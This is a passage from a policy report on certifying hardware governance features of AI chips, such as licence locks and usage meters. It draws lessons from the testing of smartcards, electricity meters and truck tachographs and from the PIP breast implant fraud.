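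Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 updates to certificates of products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the user guide so that customers would keep it switched off. That might protect a careful customer, but an owner who wanted to defeat a licence lock would switch the feature on.

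### Why an AI chip is harder to certify than a bank card

Roche describes the design rule for card chips as "simpler-is-safer". A card chip creates and stores keys, signs messages, checks signatures and does little else. This leaves an attacker few ways in and gives a laboratory a manageable amount to examine. An AI chip is different in several respects:

- **Size.** The H100's 80 billion transistors are too many for a laboratory to examine in the same detail.
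- **Heat.** A card chip can treat an unusual temperature or voltage as a sign of attack and shut down. An AI chip's temperature and power use change sharply in normal operation, so its sensors would have to tolerate more or raise many false alarms.
- **Memory.** A card chip keeps its secrets on a single piece of silicon. An AI chip constantly exchanges data with separate memory chips, and an owner could try to read or alter that data on the way.
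- **Firmware.** Card chips change little after sale, while AI chip designers regularly release firmware to fix faults and improve performance.

Makers of card chips accept slow, older technology in exchange for security. Roche notes that certification delays leave them selling hardware that can seem outdated. If a designer of AI chips did the same, it would lose customers to rivals selling faster chips.

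*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. Certification could help with some of them.

| Obstacle | Evidence or example | What certification could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated security features from leading companies | Test whether a new design resists the same kinds of attack |
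| Weak security practices | Companies rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their chips | Make such attacks a condition of the certificate |
| Performance against security | Protection can slow a chip or delay its release | Little, unless the law makes the certificate compulsory |
| Untrusted supply chain | A rival country may have designed or made the chip | Compare a sample of chips with the approved design |
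| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Treat the owner as an attacker in every test |
| Flaws that nobody can repair | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion | Find more flaws before sale, but not repair them afterwards |

The security of some devices has improved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that people often broke the security of iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Apple had strong commercial reasons to make its phones more secure, while a chip designer has much weaker reasons to strengthen a governance feature that its customers dislike.

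### Would it be enough to certify a small security component?

One way around these difficulties is to put the keys in a small, separate part of the chip and certify only that part. Security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* often favoured such dedicated components. Leading AI chips lacked them at the time, and Nvidia's GPUs relied on a processor with broader functions.

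A small component could be nearly as simple as a card chip, so a laboratory could plausibly evaluate it at AVA_VAN level 5. The manufacturer could also reuse it in several generations of AI chips without waiting for a completely new evaluation each year.

But customers can misuse a certified component. Janovsky and colleagues describe a smartcard that leaked its signing keys even though the card and its cryptographic software were both certified. The software offered one set of functions with protection against such leaks and a faster set without it. The card's designers had probably used the faster set by mistake, although the component's documents mentioned the difference.

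For governance features, the connection between the component and the rest of the chip would be the likeliest target:

- **Location verification.** If the component were a separate part on the circuit board, an owner might remove it, leave it in Singapore to answer the landmarks and run the AI chip elsewhere. The chip would have to be unable to work without it.
- **Usage metering.** The component would sign whatever count it received. If the owner could lower the count on the way, the result would be a false total with a valid signature.
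- **Licence lock.** The component could correctly reject an expired licence while the rest of the chip, cut off from it, carried on computing. Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of security blocks through the circuits is meant to prevent this, but it gives the laboratory much more than a small component to examine.

Certifying the component alone would therefore not be enough for any of the three. It comes closest for location verification, which needs little more than a protected key and a known reply time. Common Criteria already allows one evaluation to build on another, as when a passport's certificate relies on an earlier one for its chip. Evaluations of an AI chip could follow the same pattern, with one covering the component and another covering its connections to the rest of the chip.

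### How a certificate ages

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. The manufacturer can ask for an update to the certificate after a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the EUCC rules on such changes. Even a change in the environment where the manufacturer develops the product counts as minor only if it does not affect the existing security measures.

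Frequent security fixes would force the regulator to choose between firmware that nobody has evaluated and firmware with a known flaw. A small component whose firmware rarely changed would reduce this problem, provided updates to the rest of the chip could not affect it.

A certificate also ages when the product stays the same, because attacks get easier. AI could speed this up. In the earlier example, an attack scored 33 points because it needed an expert, three weeks and secret design documents. Suppose an AI system lets a merely proficient attacker develop the attack in under a week:

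| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Under a week to find the attack, instead of three weeks | −1 |
| Proficient attacker instead of an expert, to find it | −3 |
| Proficient attacker instead of an expert, to repeat it | −2 |
| New total | 27 |

The score is now below 31, so an unaltered chip that passed last year would fail today. The score would fall further if the system could also work out the secret design from measurements. Laboratories can use the same AI systems to find flaws before sale, which may help new chips more than old ones. The regulator would need to regularly re-evaluate chips already in data centres and have a plan for those that fail.

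The mathematics behind a signature can weaken too. If someone broke the signature method in an AI chip, a certificate for its key storage could be accurate but useless, because an attacker who can calculate a key, as with ROCA, doesn't need to extract it. The manufacturer could switch to another method through a firmware update, but only if the chip can run the new method and can still reliably recognise genuine updates. If the chip checks updates with the broken method, the owner could forge one that removes the licence lock. An evaluation should therefore test whether the manufacturer can replace every signature method in the chip, including the one that protects updates. If the circuits fix a method permanently, as they might in Petrie's security blocks, the only remedy would be to replace the chip.

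## Electricity meters and truck tachographs: certified devices that owners may want to cheat

Of the devices that notified bodies already certify, the electricity meter is the closest to a usage meter. It measures how much electricity a customer uses, and the customer pays less if it reads low. Users have even more reason to cheat a tachograph, which records how long a truck has been driven, because the driver and the operator can both earn money from unrecorded hours.

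### How a notified body certifies an electricity meter

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive, covers electricity meters for homes, shops and light industry. The manufacturer can use either type examination (module B) followed by module D or F, or module H1. It can't use module C to vouch for its own production, although the Cyber Resilience Act would allow this for some chips.

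For random sampling under module F, the Directive requires that a lot in which 7% of the meters are faulty have at most a 5% chance of passing. A notified body could meet this requirement by testing 66 meters and accepting the lot if at most one fails. But a lot with one faulty meter in 100 would then pass about 86% of the time, so the same test applied to chips would rarely catch a lot in which only a few had been altered.

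Several of the Directive's requirements would suit a usage meter on a chip:

- The meter may have no feature likely to make fraud easier.
- Nobody may be able to reset the running total during use.
- Any interference with critical hardware or software must leave evidence.
- A connected device may not distort the measurement.

The type certificate must also describe the seals and software identification, so that an inspector can compare an installed meter with the approved one. The certificate is valid for ten years, and the notified body can renew it.

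WELMEC, a group of European measurement authorities, gives more detailed advice on software. Its *Software Guide* (2015) calls this guidance "purely advisory", so manufacturers may protect their meters in other ways. *Guide 7.2* (2026) describes an audit trail, a time-stamped record of events such as software updates and changes to a meter's settings. On an AI chip, this could show an inspector when the owner had loaded new firmware. A companion guide, *Guide 7.6 Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026), helps assessors judge whether the manufacturer's protection is adequate. The manufacturer chooses who carries out this risk assessment.

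Despite these requirements, the Directive is ambiguous about a dishonest owner. Under its essential requirements, manufacturers must consider "any foreseeable misuse". But according to its preamble, a meter counts as non-compliant only under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". CENELEC's *EN 50470-3:2022* (2022), the European standard for testing these meters' accuracy, does not cover detecting or preventing tampering. A law on usage meters would have to be clearer, and the accompanying standard would have to cover attacks by the owner.

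### What a 2% error would mean for a training run

No meter is perfectly accurate, so the law sets a maximum permissible error. The Directive's annex on electricity meters defines three accuracy classes. Between 5 and 30 °C, the usual limit is 3.5% for class A, 2% for class B and 1% or less for class C. The limits are wider in extreme heat or cold, where a class B meter may be wrong by up to 4%.

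Suppose a usage meter had a permissible error of 2%, and a developer trained a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act:

0.02 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^23 operations

A group of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 14 hours to do that much work. This is a small margin for a training run that lasts weeks, but it matters near the threshold. If the meter read 9.9 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from about 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25, so a regulator could not tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold. The regulator could be sure only if the reading was below 9.8 × 10^24, in which case the developer had stayed under, or above 1.02 × 10^25, in which case it had gone over.

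Adding up readings from many chips would reduce the percentage error if the chips' errors were random and independent. With 10,000 chips, each wrong by up to 2%, the typical error in the total would be no more than about 0.02%. But chips of the same design would probably have the same errors, and if every chip counted 2% low, the total would be 2% low too. To prevent this kind of bias, the annex forbids a meter to exploit its permissible error or "systematically favour any party", and a law on usage meters would need the same rule.

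A permissible error also means little without a list of the conditions in which it applies. For electricity meters, these include temperature, voltage and electrical disturbances, and laboratories generally vary one at a time while holding the others steady. For a usage meter on a chip, the most important condition would be the kind of program the chip runs. A meter could be accurate to 2% on every program the laboratory tested and still miss half the work done by a program it didn't test.

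### Certified meters that read almost seven times too high

In 2016, researchers at the University of Twente and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences found a similar gap in the tests for electricity meters. They tested nine electronic meters, made between 2004 and 2014, with ordinary heaters, lamps and dimmers. All nine were certified and met the legal requirements, but five read far too high, with one reading 582% too high, almost seven times the true consumption. Two others read about 30% too low.

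Leferink, Keyer and Melentjev (2016), in *Static Energy Meter Errors Caused by Conducted Electromagnetic Interference*, describe the experiments. In one of them, they connected four electronic meters in series with an old-fashioned meter with a rotating disc, which served as the reference. They ran each test for at least 24 hours, using a heater, energy-saving lamps, LED lamps or a combination. Once a dimmer cut off half or more of each wave of current, three of the four meters misread badly. With lamps connected, the two Rogowski-coil meters read far too low when the dimmer cut off half of each wave, and far too high when it cut off more:

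| Current sensor in the meter | Year made | Error without dimming | Error with half of each wave cut off | Error with heavier dimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coil | 2013 | −4% to −2% | −52% to +5% | +122% to +265% |
| Rogowski coil | 2007 | −11% to −3% | −53% to +5% | +105% to +276% |
| Current transformer | 2007 | −7% to −3% | −6% to +3% | −10% to −1% |
| Hall sensor | 2014 | −7% to −3% | −28% to −2% | −46% to +2% |

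The researchers found the 582% error when they repeated the measurements with more meters on the normal mains supply. Single-phase meters, which they tested separately, stayed within their specifications.

*Static electricity meters* (Hartman and van den Brom, 2023) explains how the high readings arose. A Rogowski coil measures how quickly the current changes, and the meter's electronics use this to calculate the current. A dimmer makes the current jump, so the coil produces a very large signal. The electronics cut off the top of that signal and so calculate the wrong current.

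The official tests had missed this because they did not include such sudden jumps. A customer who doubted their meter could ask for a retest, but Leferink and colleagues found that laboratories did retests with a smooth wave and a simple load. A meter that misread at home could therefore pass, and the customer would have to pay for the test.

Low readings would be the bigger concern for a usage meter. If a meter read 53% too low, as one of the Rogowski-coil meters did in the worst case, a developer could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations before the meter showed 10^25.

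### Was the interference realistic?

According to BEAMA's *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017), the European smart-metering industry group ESMIG argued in reply that the interference in the Twente tests far exceeded EU limits for household equipment and would not occur "in any imaginable normal household scenario".

Evidence from Dutch homes at first supported the industry. A minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that field checks had found no meter outside its permitted error. Investigators who followed up complaints to a television programme replaced two meters with technical defects, but neither was a smart meter. They attributed other high bills to causes such as a growing family or new appliances. The Twente estimate that at least 750,000 households had potentially inaccurate meters was therefore not an estimate of how many households received wrong bills.

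But the claim that such interference could not occur in practice was wrong. Van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, recorded currents at homes, a livestock farm, an ice cream parlour and other sites, then replayed some of them on 16 meters from six European countries. Some meters misread by several hundred per cent, including some that had passed the existing interference tests.

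The 2021 study also gave the industry some support. It accepted that the original combination of a dimmer and non-dimmable lamps was "rather extreme and hypothetical". It found that single appliances caused larger errors than the mixture of appliances in a real building, and that many of the meters performed well. The study deliberately used recordings that were likely to cause problems, so its results do not show how often customers receive a wrong bill.

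NPL's *smart meters running backwards* (2021) describes an even more awkward case, in which switching on a television pushed a household's measured consumption below zero, as if the home were generating electricity. Hartman and van den Brom trace this to an ordinary remote-controlled switch that also worked as a dimmer. Before someone installed the switch, measured consumption had been around 250 watts.

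The residents found the effect by accident, but anyone who learned of it could buy the same kind of switch on purpose. ESMIG's argument about normal households doesn't cover deliberate use. It would be even weaker for AI chips, because the owner decides which programs they run. A developer could try thousands of versions of a program, compare the meter's count with the work it knew it had done, and keep the version the meter undercounted most.

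### Twelve years to change the rules

Researchers and regulators agreed on better tests much faster than they could write them into European law:

- **2016:** The Twente researchers publish their results.
- **2020:** The IEC (2020), an international standards organisation, adds tests for rapid changes in load and for interference between 2 and 150 kHz to its standard for high-accuracy meters.
- **2021:** van den Brom and colleagues show that simplified versions of real currents cause similar errors, so laboratories could use them as standard tests.
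- **2022:** CENELEC publishes a new version of the European standard.
- **2024:** CENELEC's *EN 50470-3:2022/prA1* (2024) registers a proposal to amend that version.
- **2026:** The EU amends the Measuring Instruments Directive.
- **2028:** Member states must apply the amendment from October.

Hartman and van den Brom report that the Netherlands did not wait for this process to finish. New Dutch meters have to work correctly with all the test currents.

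The amendment, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that the technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years. It limits errors from interference between 2 and 150 kHz for meters in electric-vehicle chargers, but adds no such limit for household meters. It allows a remote display to replace the one on the meter if the result can be traced to the meter and tampering leaves evidence. Certificates issued under the old rules before October 2028 can remain valid until their expiry dates, in some cases as late as April 2038.

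*Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters* (2025), by the Dutch testing company NMi, explains that the 2006 harmonised standard no longer gave a presumption of conformity and that its successors did not yet have harmonised status. NMi decided to require the newer standards anyway. If a manufacturer changes only the software of an older meter, NMi assesses that part against the new standard and does not repeat unrelated tests.

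These delays were tolerable for electricity meters because their basic job hardly changes. If a chip designer released a new generation every year, twelve generations would appear between the Twente results and the new rules. Developers might also have found new ways to divide or represent calculations, so a fixed list of test programs would soon be out of date. A notified body would need the freedom to add programs as soon as someone found one that a chip's meter measured incorrectly.

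### Who checks a meter after installation?

The Measuring Instruments Directive mostly covers meters up to their sale and first use. National law applies afterwards. In the Netherlands, electricity network operators test samples of installed meters every year under rules approved by the national regulator, according to their trade association, Netbeheer Nederland (2024). They group meters by kind, type and year of manufacture. A schedule in Netbeheer Nederland (2025) lists the first check after five years and further checks every five years.

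If a sample fails, the network company has 18 months to replace every meter in the group, according to a leaflet from Agentschap Telecom, the regulator at the time. This is a stronger remedy than withdrawing a type certificate. But a similar rule for AI chips could be extremely expensive, and the owner would fight it.

Testing a sample of each meter type is a good way to find a design that drifts with age, but it will probably miss one customer who has tampered with a meter. Inspectors can also repeat the original mistake if they test an installed meter with a smooth current, because they will pass a meter that fails when a dimmer is in use. EURAMET's *EMPIR project provides metrology to underpin confidence in adoption of smart electricity* describes a better check for disputed bills, in which an inspector can leave a portable reference meter connected beside the customer's own. Inspectors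 could similarly measure a data centre's electricity supply. If the chips used far more power than their reported work would need, that would be a reason to look closer, although inefficient software could also be the cause.

The Dutch system works partly because the network company, not the household, is responsible for the meter. Holiday parks, by contrast, use their own meters to divide energy costs among guests, and Agentschap Telecom (2021) found that the parks had no comparable quality system. Like a holiday park, a data centre that owned chips with usage meters would control the meters and have a financial interest in the readings.

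### The tachograph: a device built for dishonest users

EU law limits how long truck drivers may drive without a rest. The tachograph records their driving time, speed, breaks and some of the truck's positions. A driver who falsifies the record can work longer, and the operator can deliver more goods with the same truck.

Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, the EU's tachograph law, does not use notified bodies. A public type-approval authority in a member state approves each model, and only after the manufacturer has three certificates:

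| Certificate | Who issues it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The type-approval authority | The device measures and records correctly |
| Security | A certification body recognised by the European Commission, using Common Criteria | The device resists attacks |
| Interoperability | A laboratory under the Commission's authority | The device works with other manufacturers' equipment and drivers' cards |

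The division is useful because a device can pass one test and fail another. A usage meter could count correctly and still have a key that is easy to steal. It could also be secure but produce reports that a regulator's software can't read.

After a tachograph is approved, the certification body must test at least every two years whether someone with publicly available knowledge could exploit known weaknesses. If it finds that they could, the manufacturer may not put more of those devices on the market. By contrast, the notified body for an electricity meter has no fixed date for retesting the approved type.

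A well-protected device can still record false data. In many trucks, a sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to the tachograph. Drivers discovered that a strong magnet could stop the sensor from detecting movement. The encryption still worked, but the sensor sent authentic signals that the truck was standing still. Later rules required better sensors and a second source of information about the truck's movement. A chip's usage meter could also need a second source to check its readings against.

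Newer tachographs also record position automatically at the start and end of the working day, after every three hours of driving and at border crossings. The latest version can check digital signatures in the messages from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. An attacker can't forge a valid signature but may still be able to mislead the receiver by rebroadcasting a genuine signal. Satellite positioning would not help to locate chips in a data centre that the signals can't reach.

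### Workshops, roadside checks and penalties

The tachograph differs from a boiler or an AI chip mainly in what happens after sale. Only approved workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers may install one. They seal its connections, and an approved workshop must inspect every unit at least every two years. The workshop tests the unit's accuracy, checks the seals and looks for devices that could manipulate the record.

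The workshop has a conflict of interest too, because truck operators are its customers. Member states therefore have to audit workshops regularly and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of them each year. An operator may still find a workshop willing to help it cheat, but that workshop could lose its business over the fraud.

Police and transport inspectors can stop trucks between workshop visits. Newer tachographs help them choose which trucks to stop by sending a short-range radio message with warnings, such as an attempted security breach or a conflict between two measurements of movement. The law does not allow automatic fines based on this message, so an officer has to stop the truck and investigate. CSET's researchers similarly proposed treating a missing reply from a chip as a lead rather than proof of smuggling.

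EU law requires member states to check at least 3% of drivers' working days. For someone who works 220 days a year, that is fewer than seven days a year. A roadside check can cover the current day and the previous 56, or about 40 working days, so a country could meet the minimum by checking each driver about once every six years. Many countries may do more, but deterrence at the minimum rate depends on severe penalties. Drivers can be punished for offences, the law also holds their transport companies responsible, and a company that uses a manipulation device can lose its operating licence.

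The number of manipulated tachographs that inspectors find is a poor guide to how many there are. Officers tend to stop suspicious trucks, which raises the share of inspected trucks with violations, but they miss well-hidden devices. A regulator of AI chips would have the same difficulty unless it also inspected some data centres at random.

A government could copy much of this system, though chips would be harder to reach than trucks:

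| Tachograph rule | Possible rule for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop inspects each unit every two years | An inspector checks the seals and signed counts of every chip | The owner has to let the inspector in |
| Officers stop trucks on the road | Inspectors make unannounced visits to data centres | Chips do not pass through public places |
| The device warns nearby officers of possible tampering | The chip sends tamper warnings to a regulator | The owner can disconnect the chip |
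| Drivers and operators face penalties | Owners face fines or lose the right to buy more chips | The owner may be abroad or may have vanished |

The number of inspections need not be an obstacle. A million chips, at eight per server, would fill 125,000 servers. To check each server once over two years, with 250 working days a year, inspectors would have to check 250 a day. They could read the signed counts electronically and spend most of their time on seals and signs of physical tampering. But they would need to know where the servers were. Smuggled chips can be harder to find than trucks with manipulated tachographs, because the trucks still have to use the roads, while a chip can stay in one building until it is obsolete.

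## The PIP breast implants: a fraud that passed its audits

Manufacturers, as well as owners, can cheat with certified products. In the 2000s, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its silicone breast implants with a gel that was not in the approved design. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company for years without noticing. A chip manufacturer could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version of a chip for examination and selling another.

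An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France. Not all of these implants contained the undeclared gel, but PIP's records were too unreliable to show which ones did.

### What PIP declared and what it used

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. The company's technical file listed a medical-grade gel from Nusil, an American supplier, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

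AFSSAPS, then the French agency for the safety of health products, reconstructed the case from official archives in *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012). According to its chronology, TÜV Rheinland first audited PIP over two days in July 1997 and certified its quality system that October. The certificate covered silicone gel implants from June 1999. TÜV Rheinland's auditors returned four times between October 1998 and the end of 2001, including twice in 2000.

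French authorities did their own checks before allowing the gel implants onto the French market. In December 2000, AFSSAPS suspended the implants because PIP had not supplied enough data on leakage and on how the body would react to the gel. PIP sent more test results, some of them for Nusil's materials, and the agency lifted the suspension in April 2001.

AFSSAPS inspected the factory that June and found a batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of the Nusil gel in the wrong proportions. PIP recalled the batch. The agency also asked PIP to send five implants for testing. It was satisfied with the company's answers and the test results, and did not inspect PIP again until 2010.

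The sources disagree about when the fraud began. A French appeal court dated it to late 2002, in which case the inspectors may have had nothing to find in 2001. TÜV Rheinland says only that PIP used the undeclared gel "at least temporarily". AFSSAPS found that the vast majority of the gel PIP used while the implants were on sale did not meet the requirements.

The agency's later tests showed that the gel varied from batch to batch and irritated the skin of rabbits. French cancer experts found no evidence that it increased the risk of cancer. The government still advised surgeons to offer removal of the implants as a precaution.

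### Ten days to hide the evidence

Mas told French police that TÜV Rheinland announced its audits about ten days in advance. Employees used that time to remove documents about the undeclared gel and hide its containers. When the auditors arrived, PIP gave them a design file, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all described the Nusil gel.

The paperwork was harder to falsify completely, because PIP had to buy its gel from someone. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each:

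100,000 × 0.3 kg = 30,000 kg, or 30 tonnes

If the company's invoices show that it bought only 8 tonnes of the declared gel, the other 22 tonnes came from somewhere else. Moving containers out of the factory would not change this. It could forge invoices, but an auditor could ask the supplier how much gel it had sold to the company.

The appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland's audit on 24–26 November 2004 should have revealed the discrepancies in PIP's material records, according to the summary of a judgment by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The fraud continued for more than five years after that audit.

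### Warnings that reached different people

PIP had attracted attention long before 2010. In 1996, anonymous letters accused it of failing to report incidents and recalls. After an investigation, the health ministry suspended one of PIP's saline implants over a risk of rupture, then allowed it back on sale in 1997.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in May 2000 and sent a warning letter in June about breaches of good manufacturing practice. The inspection was a reason to look more closely at the company, though it concerned saline implants for the American market and so was not evidence of the gel fraud. French authorities did not know about the letter at the time.

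The most direct warnings came from surgeons. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, a summary of the agency's review, gives the number of reports about PIP's gel implants that health professionals submitted:

| Period | Reports | Reports of ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 30 | 10 |
| 2004–2006 | 27 | 13 |
| 2007 | 8 | 6 |
| 2008 | 34 | 21 |
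| 2009 | 41 | 29 |

These numbers are tiny for a product with hundreds of thousands of users. From 2004 to 2006, most reports came from PIP itself. Until 2009, the reported rupture rate was similar to that of other manufacturers. AFSSAPS did not analyse the 2008 data until mid-2009, when it had the sales figures.

Many ruptures went unreported at the time. In the 21 months after the agency suspended the implants in March 2010, there were 11 times as many incident reports as in the previous nine years, and many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. One surgeon had written to the agency repeatedly in those two years without getting a reply.

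AFSSAPS summoned PIP at the end of 2009, after the rise in reports, an alert from a surgeon and a tip-off about the company. PIP's answers were inconsistent, so the agency inspected it on 16–18 March 2010 and found that it was filling implants with a different gel from the one it had declared. AFSSAPS suspended sales and use of the implants on 29 March, and TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates.

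AFSSAPS doubted that a surprise visit would have exposed PIP years earlier, because the fraud was so elaborate. The agency had an interest in that view, since it had carried out no inspections between 2001 and 2010. However, it also recommended more surprise inspections, in which inspectors would compare raw material purchases with finished products and take samples for laboratory tests. An inspection of that kind would have been much more likely to expose the fraud than a surprise tour of the factory.

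### What TÜV Rheinland had to do

The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices let PIP choose its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved the company's complete quality system, much as a notified body would under module H, and then audited it, usually once a year. From 2003, breast implants were in the highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland also had to review the design file.

PIP had to tell TÜV Rheinland before it changed a raw material. The directive allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products but did not say how often, and it left TÜV Rheinland free to rely mostly on documents that PIP had written. It also did not require notified bodies to send audit reports to national authorities automatically, so AFSSAPS never received TÜV Rheinland's annual reports on PIP.

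### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had examined PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required.

The EU Court ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether patients could claim compensation from them.

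The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence. This reasoning gives assessors an awkward incentive to ask for fewer records, because they will then come across less evidence and have to investigate less often.

### Ten years of reversals in France

French courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless with the evidence it did have. Their answers changed repeatedly:

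- **2013:** The commercial court in Toulon holds TÜV Rheinland liable and awards about 1,700 women interim payments of €3,400 each. The company pays €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.
- **2015:** The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence finds that the company met its obligations. The women have to return the money.
- **January 2017:** In a larger case, the Toulon court again holds the company liable. It awards €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving 20,000 women from 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.
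- **2018:** The Cour de cassation overturns the 2015 decision and sends that case to the Paris appeal court.
- **February 2021:** The Aix court upholds the 2017 judgments. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that it accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205, whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model.
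- **May 2021:** The Paris court holds the company liable, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.
- **May 2023:** The Cour de cassation overturns all or part of the appeal judgments and sends the case to Lyon.
- **2024:** The Cour de cassation rules twice more on when a certifier can be liable.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its job was to verify PIP's procedures rather than test finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the other gel and gave auditors extensive documents about the declared one. It also points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, a finding that became final in 2018.

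The women argued that an auditor who relies on a company's documents must at least check whether they are consistent. PIP's records of purchases and production did not match, and TÜV Rheinland had the right to visit without notice and investigate. Patients could not examine the gel, so they had to rely on the notified body. In May 2021, the Paris court agreed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

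These positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because PIP could deceive TÜV Rheinland even though a more careful auditor would have noticed. The criminal courts had to decide whether PIP committed fraud, while the civil courts had to decide whether its auditor should have discovered the fraud.

Reports of the May 2023 decisions also differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Cour de cassation had definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability, while the company described the decisions as another step in a continuing dispute. Part of the explanation is that the Cour de cassation found one appeal court's ruling contradictory. That court had held the company responsible for certified implants from April 2001, even though it found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. If the company's first mistake was in November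 2004, it could not have harmed a woman who received her implants in 2003.

The 2024 rulings leave certifiers with a significant risk. According to the summary by Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances, that could have revealed the defect.

A notified body for AI chips might face less pressure from lawsuits. The women with PIP implants were injured and had a strong reason to sue, but the owner of a chip with a broken licence lock benefits from the defect. The defect might instead harm the public or a government whose export controls have failed. A law on governance features would have to specify who could claim against the assessor and for what loss. Otherwise, the assessor's main penalty for careless work would be losing its designation.

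### More surprise visits, then perhaps fewer

The EU began to tighten its rules before the PIP court cases had ended. In September 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority vet a notified body. This made it harder for a lenient government to let a weak body keep operating.

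The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. Auditors must keep the timing secret and test samples from the factory or the market. For the highest-risk devices, they must also compare the quantity of materials with the number of finished products where appropriate. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years by the appeal court's dates, so a body that followed these rules would have made at least one unannounced visit during that time.

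Stricter rules also reduced the number of assessors. About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices in 2012, and all of them needed a new designation under the Regulation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that very few had one when the Regulation took effect in May 2021, which created bottlenecks. By December 2025, 51 bodies were designated.

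The shortage mattered because devices already on the market needed new certificates too. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to keep hospitals from running out of important products. A law on governance features could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it took effect before enough bodies could assess AI chips, legislators would have to choose between blocking sales and postponing the checks.

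The Commission now wants to simplify the system, and estimates that its proposals would save more than €3 billion a year. They would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews. Notified bodies would also have to distinguish between changes that need their approval and changes that the manufacturer can make alone. The manufacturer and the notified body could agree in advance on a plan for future changes.

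Such a plan could suit chip firmware. For example, an assessor might let the manufacturer fix faults in the graphics software immediately but require approval for any change to the code that checks licences.

The Commission's proposal on unannounced audits is more controversial. Notified bodies currently have to make some of these audits at random. According to BEUC's *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), the proposal would allow unannounced audits only "for cause", meaning after a safety concern or a request from an authority. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objects that patients may already have been harmed by the time a warning appears.

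The manufacturers' trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), sees the changes differently. It argues that assessors could concentrate on companies with a poor record or worrying safety data instead of spending the same effort on everyone. This is a reasonable use of scarce auditors if the warning signs are reliable. In PIP's case they were not, because its reported rupture rate looked normal until 2009.

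Notified bodies also want to keep random visits. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* publicised their open letter against the proposal. The association represents Germany's TÜV companies, including TÜV Rheinland, which had relied in court on having no general duty to make such visits. Its members earn money from audits, and it also warned in its press release that the reform endangered notified bodies' finances, but this financial interest does not make the argument about PIP-style fraud wrong.

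The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband called the vote a missed opportunity for patient safety.

Relying on "for cause" visits would be riskier for AI chips than for implants. Surgeons reported at least some of the ruptures, but a chip's owner has no reason to report a missing licence lock.

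### What a prepared chip factory would look like

Suppose a manufacturer submits a chip with a working licence lock, and a notified body approves the design and the quality system. The manufacturer could then sell chips without a working lock in at least three ways:

- **Different firmware.** It loads a version that accepts any licence.
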